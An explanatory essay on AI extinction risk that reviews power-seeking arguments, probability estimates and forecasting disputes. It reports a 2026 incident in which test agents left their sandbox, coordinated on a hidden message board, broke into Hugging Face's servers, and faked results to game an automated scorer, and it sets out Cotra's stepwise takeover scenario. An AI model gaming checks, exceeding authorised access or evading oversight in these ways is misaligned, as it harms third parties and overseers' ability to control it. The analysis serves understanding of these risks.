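These results are poor evidence that the models intend to cull people. A doctor with one bed and two patients has to choose one, but doesn't want the other to die. The models that ranked nationalities could answer only by picking a letter. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions. In the server room scenario, the models acted against one man who stood in their way, and nothing suggested that they wanted fewer people to exist.

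A hospital could do serious harm by letting a language model rank patients, because the ranking might be biased or change with the wording of the request. A published rule for allocating scarce organs or beds, such as the British liver score, is more consistent, and people can argue about its criteria. A language model might help staff find relevant facts in a patient's notes without choosing between patients.

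If a hospital wants to use a model's ranking, it should test the model in the setting where staff will use it. Testers could submit the same record many times, changing only the patient's nationality, religion or sex, and check whether the priority changes without a medical reason. They should also let the model declare a tie or pass the case to a person, because forcing a choice can create a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to stay neutral.

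Ruling out rare failures takes far more testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model wrongly cancels fewer than one alert in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic runs with no wrong cancellations. A simpler precaution is to let the model add emergency calls but never cancel them. A bizarre reply might then send an ambulance unnecessarily, but it couldn't stop an automatic call for help.

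## AI systems that escape human control

A rule that lets a model add emergency calls but never cancel them protects people only while someone can enforce it. Many warnings about extinction concern AI systems that escape such rules because they pursue goals nobody gave them and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Unlike killings by terrorists or murderous governments, deaths caused by such a system could occur without any person or AI intending them.

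### The argument in five premises

People who expect such systems to kill everyone usually reason like this:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people, including at planning, persuasion and inventing technology.
2. Their goals differ from ours, because developers can't instil goals precisely.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and by staying in operation, so the systems seek both.
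4. People don't notice and correct the systems in time.
5. People die, either as a side effect of what the systems do or because they are in the way.

Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine, a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make paperclips, is mainly an argument about why an AI might keep using resources and try to stay in operation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he explains that the machine has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one. Setting a modest target may not help. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never completely rule out a counting error, so it might keep using resources to check. An engineer could tell it to stop at 99 per cent certainty, but would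 first have to notice the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focus on why the goals would differ. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without writing goals into its code or knowing what inside the model produces those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. An AI could similarly do well in training and then pursue something else once it had new options.

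The comparison leaves out that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and plan a correction, although they can correct only the behaviour they find. Anthropic, for example, found that its models resorted to blackmail in tests and trained later ones not to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asks whether people will be able to build systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power, whether people will have strong reasons to build them, and whether safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. He then asks whether some systems will seek power on a large scale, whether they will permanently disempower humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this analysis doesn't imply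 that every capable AI must seek power. Carlsmith's argument also ends with disempowerment, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would die.

None of these arguments depends on AI hating people. A farmer who ploughs a field kills mice without ill will. A chatbot's friendly manner is therefore little reassurance. Sienicki and Sienicki think that asking whether AI will hate humanity distracts people from more useful questions, such as what a system is pursuing, what it can do and when people could intervene.

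### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents shared discoveries, assigned each other work and developed rules for settling conflicts. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four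 private code repositories. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they assumed wouldCheck their work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported early on that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't included any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

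The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it seemed likely to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. This rate can't be generalised to how often these models attack companies, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never appeared on the board, and those that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

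The Hugging Face attack was one of many such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents that left their test environments to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently hadn't solved the problem in the two months since the attack, but it had found the fault before release.

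### Goals, resources and survival

These cases give some support to the premise about differing goals. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could attack the software it had assigned, but the agents tried to get a pass mark by any route they could find. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the internal research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents were already using an earlier message board. Training may therefore have rewarded the habit. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose.

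A goal of passing a test is still very different from a goal incompatible with human life. Wijk and colleagues report no goal of harming people. Their agreed scope with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The agents also collected resources, including internet access, administrator rights and the use of another company's rented computing. This roughly fits Bostrom's argument, since each of these could help with almost any task. The agents' behavior fit his prediction about survival less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks if the experiments failed, and other agents pressed them to do it. One agent decided against such a risk and deleted its experiment minutes before handing in its work. But it cited the danger to its score, and handing in the work would end its run anyway.

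The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the project outlasted the agents that began it. The newer agent directed hundreds of others. A group like that could be harder to stop than a single machine that tries to stay switched on, because the group can continue after losing any one member.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines didn't evolve that way. Stuart Russell answered that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun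 replied that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without limits on how it pursued its goal.

The Hugging Face attack supports Russell's account of how power-seeking arises. Nobody had given the agents a drive for power, and they gathered access because it was useful. LeCun could reply that the engineers had left out the limits. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure their full ability, and OpenAI says those safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. His reply would depend on the company's own assessment and on engineers not making such mistakes. OpenAI had restarted its tests believing it had fixed the earlier problem, and the new message board appeared the next day.

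### Eight days to notice

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, though they admit that the two have no common scale. Time can serve as a rough common scale for a single incident.

An early warning sign came on 12 May, when an agent left the first request for help in a shared software store. By about the end of May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July, so OpenAI shut down the store, wiped it and blocked the known weaknesses. When tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

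The agents first breached Hugging Face on 11 July and were running their own code on its servers about 11 hours later. OpenAI, which developed the agents, noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had cut them off and announced the intrusion.

Luck may have helped too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably ended them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One agent received an error message, concluded the server was probably overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

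These agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had nowhere else to run. RAND listed the ability to keep running without human support among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and nothing in the incident suggests that these agents had it.

Ajeya Cotra nevertheless came away alarmed. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks a takeover could go like this:

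1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They compromise the systems that are meant to detect them.
3. The company builds more capable models, and the hidden group draws them in.
4. The company hands over more of its work until the group controls the development of AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

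Her percentage is a personal impression, since there is no scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. The agents in July also did little to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked results, but the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

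She predicted in August 2026 that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation. Her prediction was about an ability, but some of her readers took it as a date for the takeover itself. Testers can check for the ability in controlled trials. They would have more trouble ruling out a real hidden operation, because a good one would leave no obvious signs.

### The "normal technology" dispute

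In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the making of useful products and from the time people take to adopt them. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since mistakes on real roads can cause serious harm. They also examined about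 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, and found that most used statistical methods several decades old. If powerful AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to find its faults while the damage is small.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Doctors and officials can open a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to buy a system. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

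The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. And a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. But by 2026 American forces were using AI to rank targets in a war, and few tasks have graver consequences. Although commanders still approved the strikes, this is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would spread slowly in such high-stakes work.

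The Hugging Face attack also poses a problem for their view that the risks lie mainly in deploying AI rather than developing it, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A company can use its own models before the rest of the economy adopts them. The AI Futures Project makes the same point, and expects AI laboratories to use the newest systems almost immediately.

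The response to the attack looks much more normal. Hugging Face locked the intruders out, OpenAI reported the software flaw to its maker, and outside investigators published their findings. Other industries have become safer through accidents and investigations like this, because people survived to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would leave no one alive to do so.

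Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. The investigation suggests what that work might involve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that reading the agents' records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

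### Does intelligence give a machine power?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, which they consider too vague to place on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies by citing a 2017 paper that jokingly used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, even though a jumbo jet is obviously larger. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that "superintelligence" has no meaning, but it doesn't show how much power extra intelligence would bring.

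A better reply is that people may give AI systems power themselves. The AI Futures Project expects the users that matter most to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. It accepts that industry will be slower, because companies must rebuild factories and make robots, but thinks AI could help with the engineering and paperwork.

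The agents in July gained a good deal of power over computers but none over factories, laboratories or weapons. A more capable group might pay or deceive people into doing physical work for it. It would still need workers not to ask questions, suppliers to deliver, and authorities not to notice. Intelligence would help with all of that, but each person involved could cause the plan to fail.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

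AI systems don't need to improve themselves to surpass people, since human researchers could build more capable ones at the usual pace. Self-improvement matters because it would leave people less time to find and correct mistakes.

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that it expected a self-reinforcing loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in this research to keep growing gradually, as it has so far. They also doubt that more research means faster progress, citing a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas have a harder time in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project agrees that there may be no sudden jump, but expects progress to be extremely fast even if it is continuous.

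A calculation with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation helps researchers finish the next in 20 per cent less time. The second generation then takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7, so ten generations take about four and a half years. If instead the problems get harder faster than AI gets more helpful, so that each generation takes 10 per cent longer than the last, ten generations take almost 16 years. AI does much of the work in both cases, so measuring its share of the work isn't enough to determine which one is happening.

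The same caution applies to figures about programming. The AI Futures Project cites the head of Microsoft, who said in 2025 that AI was already writing 30 per cent of the company's code. But if half of a 100-day research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days, more than half the original time. To speed up research much more, AI would also have to reduce the waiting, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one.

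Narayanan and Kapoor think that the need for contact with the outside world will limit how fast AI can learn. Drugs and economic policies, for instance, have to be tested on people. The AI Futures Project objects that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so two decades can't be the minimum time needed to learn driving, and AI may learn to manage with less data. This objection is fair for driving but applies less well to a drug whose side effects take five years to appear, although research on AI itself has few delays of that sort.

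The signs in 2026 favoured the AI Futures Project more than its critics. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's November report. The Hugging Face agents also ran their own research projects for several days, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a single long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached. But in the period they examined, the group never found the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. The agents also sometimes coordinated poorly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none answered.

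### Why a system in control might kill people

An AI that escaped human control would still need some reason to do things that killed people. Besides the endless computing that Soares fears, he and Yudkowsky suggest that it might take the land and energy that people depend on, or see people as a threat because they could build a second superintelligence that competed with it.

Each of these reasons depends on how the system values people. Like a ruler with an automated economy, it would probably have the resources to feed them, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce a lasting preference of that kind, because a system with a slight liking for something human might find a strange substitute more satisfying than actual people. They may be right, but they are reasoning from analogy about a kind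 of system that nobody has built. Today's models have learned a great deal about what people value and often act on it, but experiments on them can't settle whether they would keep doing so with far more power.

An AI system's reasons for killing people would also depend on when it acted. While it still needed human workers to keep its machines running, it would have a strong reason to spare them, as a murderous ruler would. That reason would weaken as people automated those jobs. A system that misjudged how much it needed the workers could also kill them by mistake.

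## What the probability estimates mean

Researchers who assess the arguments about escaped AI often summarise their conclusion as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for Roman Yampolskiy. Much of that range reflects real disagreement, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions.

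### The best-known figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various dangers and tried to persuade one another. The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, and its *FAQ* explains the methods. The latest answers date from December 2024, but the group published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

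In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about a much smaller disaster.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone "doesn't seem unreasonable to me". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table also includes estimates that Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nikola Jurkovic gave in autumn 2026.

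| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None stated | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None stated | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
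| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None stated | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| MIT's experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Perhaps ten years | None stated | 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None | None stated | About 50% |
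| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | Extinction or disempowerment | End of 2030 | Development doesn't slow considerably | About 50% |

### Why they can't be averaged

Hubinger means the death of every human being, Christiano means a takeover that people could survive, and the surveys of researchers cover either outcome. The choice of event greatly affects the estimate. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability of AI causing a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 per cent and the experts' was 12 per cent, roughly four to six times their figures for extinction.

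Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a one in four chance of leading to extinction within the following three centuries. Multiplying the two gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction, so a headline could report the same outlook as 35 per cent or 9 per cent, depending on whether it gave the chance of takeover or of extinction.

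Christiano's older figures differ in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 per cent. That number comes from a 2023 post, where it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die at 20 per cent.

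Even people who answer the same survey may have different events in mind. One respondent at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Dario Amodei's 25 per cent estimate is vaguer, because he described the outcome to Axios only as things going "really, really badly".

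The conditions an estimate assumes can change it as much as the choice of event. Suppose someone believes that a takeover has a 20 per cent chance if development continues at full speed and 10 per cent if governments slow it down, that both courses are equally likely, and that one takeover in five ends in extinction. This person could truthfully put the risk at 20 per cent (takeover without a slowdown), 15 per cent (takeover overall) or 3 per cent (extinction). The average of these figures, about 13 per cent, is not a meaningful probability because they measure different things.

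People also differ in how much they adjust their estimates for other people's opinions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, while most sources give it as 10 to 20. Hinton has explained that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but that he lowers it because other experts are less worried. If many experts do this, an average of their estimates counts some opinions several times.

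### From ten years to one

A yearly figure makes different deadlines easier to compare. If *P* is the probability over *n* years and the risk is the same each year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10 per cent over ten years, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade" in its summary, which leaves a little over four years and raises the yearly risk to about 2.4 per cent.

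The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. Christiano reportedly put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. A steady 4 per cent a year would reach only 11.5 per cent after three years, so he must expect the risk to rise, averaging nearly 6 per cent a year over the second and third years. If all of Hubinger's 10 per cent fell in the second half of the decade, the risk in those five years would be about 2.1 per cent a year.

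### How the choice of respondents affects the answer

People who attend a summit on existential risk mostly think the risk deserves their time, so their median of 25 per cent is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Selection can have an even larger effect on a public audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question that researchers had answered in 2023. Their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. Selection explains only part of the gap, because the Harvard audience chose from bands instead of writing in a number and answered more than two years later.

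AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to every researcher it can find from six publication venues, but most of them don't reply. In the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. According to Portfolio, 51 per cent of the researchers who answered the questions on extinction or disempowerment gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if no non-respondents would have given such a probability, to about 95 per cent, if all of them would have.

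AI Impacts points out that the invitation to its 2023 survey mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 per cent of the people who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, though it can't show what researchers who didn't take part think. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less.

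An average of probability estimates leaves out people who refuse to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

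### Wording and round numbers

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", but 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a more specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

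The researchers' dates for automation are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 as the date. An occupation consists of tasks, so this 56-year gap is hard to explain by the definitions alone.

Between the last two surveys, the median estimate of the risk doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Only 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so the median would have fallen below 10 if a couple of dozen of them had chosen a lower number. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* also gives the quartiles, 1 and 25 per cent, which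 show the division among researchers better than the median does.

Another objection is that people asked for a percentage may say 5 when they mean something tiny. In one experiment, respondents first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have found this effect only once, and that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. It also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The reply is reasonable for the median estimate, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat anyone's 1 per cent as precise.

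Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for asking about extinction in these terms at all. A different question can give a different impression. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can consistently think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

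The answers also don't translate directly into a policy. In December 2024, 34 per cent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed a great deal in two years, but a different sample or question could also explain some of the difference.

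### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these figures at all, because the numbers look like the result of a method when there is none. They republished their 2024 essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they call the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts other questions about AI.

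An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Counting past deaths from AI wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from such deaths would probably give a very low estimate, but one that applies only to today's technology.

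Sometimes a good model can replace a reference class. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from the relation between size and frequency they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a threat model is the right formula, but someone still has to guess each probability.

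That leaves the forecaster's record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the original essay, argues that a good record on elections or wars wouldn't reveal whether someone exaggerates very rare events. In its example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a one-in-a-million event doesn't occur, the second forecaster loses only about 0.01 points by saying 1 per cent. Luck on other questions easily hides a loss that small, so it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

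Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Debate doesn't seem to correct this bias, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds after months of it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who predict doom know very little about biology or the other fields from which they expect disaster to come.

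The argument about scoring is strong for tiny probabilities but weaker for the largest figures in the table. If people still run the world in 2031, and AI development hasn't slowed considerably, that will count against Jurkovic's estimate. Someone who now thinks his 50 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent are equally likely to be right should then lower their credence in his estimate from 50 to about 34 per cent. That result would be evidence of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor say is lacking, though it couldn't settle the dispute alone.

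Their policy advice doesn't follow as easily. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but a reader objected that uncertainty undermines that claim too. The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because it places the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. People can accept or reject that principle of government whatever the true risk is.

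Another reader pointed out that no one can say what the risk would be if people did nothing about it. Scientists can calculate the danger from an asteroid before anyone decides whether to deflect it. But AI companies work on making their products controllable regardless, so it is unclear how much of that work an estimate already includes. When people cite a low estimate as evidence that rules are unnecessary, the estimate may depend on governments passing those rules.

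### Decisions that need some estimate

AI Impacts answers that governments can't avoid guessing, because a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is acting on some belief about its benefits and harms, even an unwritten one. The surveys also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The AI Futures Project likewise objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category.

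This reply is partly convincing, but how accurate the estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by a tenth. If the chance is 1 per cent, the measure saves 1,000 lives on average, at $1 million each. If it is 0.01 per cent, the measure saves ten lives on average, at $100 million each. American regulators commonly accept costs of up to about $13 million per life saved, so they would approve the measure in the first case and reject it in the second. They would approve a $10 million measure with the same effect in both cases, so they would not need to settle which estimate is right.

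Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A halt to AI development is much more expensive, so the case for it depends far more on whose estimate is right. They also warn against treating extinction as an unlimited loss, because then any probability above zero would justify any sacrifice to prevent it.

### How forecasters have done on nearer questions

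Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. AI Impacts' respondents have also brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

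By contrast, forecasters have overestimated practical effects. Both superforecasters and experts expected language models to help beginners in the Boston laboratory trial much more than the models did. Forecasters may underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how quickly a high score leads to results in the physical world, but a few examples can't establish that.

These errors are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI won't be able to do in a few years. They don't show that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction was also too low, because that estimate depends on what people do about powerful AI as well as on when it arrives.

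### Forecasts that governments could check

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record. The usefulness of these forecasts depends on how they define the outcome. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which are a poor measure of whether AI can do people's jobs.

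It also helps to choose questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Forecasting researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find 75 such questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The group of judges was small, but the method is a sensible way to choose questions.

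The incidents and experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest some candidates for forecasts to the end of 2027:

| Question | Who could settle it | What a "yes" might justify |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI at least double the share of beginners who complete a repeat of the Boston trial? | Researchers running a larger randomised trial | Stricter checks on DNA orders and on access to models |
| Will agents at an AI company leave their test environment and go unnoticed for more than two days? | Independent investigators with access to company records | Compulsory monitoring, and a halt to similar tests until it works |
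| Will agents in a controlled trial keep a hidden operation running for a week despite monitoring? | Outside testers | Limits on the company's own use of those agents |
| Will AI complete research projects that take a skilled person a month, without human help? | Researchers who don't know which work is the AI's | Advance notice to the government of more capable models |
| Will an attack carried out mainly by AI agents close a large hospital's computer systems for a week? | Health authorities and police | More money for backup systems and staff who can work without computers |

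Governments would have to set the thresholds and the responses before the results came in, or either side could argue afterwards that the test didn't count. They could also ask for each forecast both with and without a proposed safeguard, which would show how much forecasters expect the safeguard to help.

People who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree on some nearer-term predictions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect existing tests to become too easy for AI by 2028. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks and to remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029. If AI becomes that reliable sooner, both sides' forecasts will have been too cautious, and governments will have less time to prepare than either side expected.
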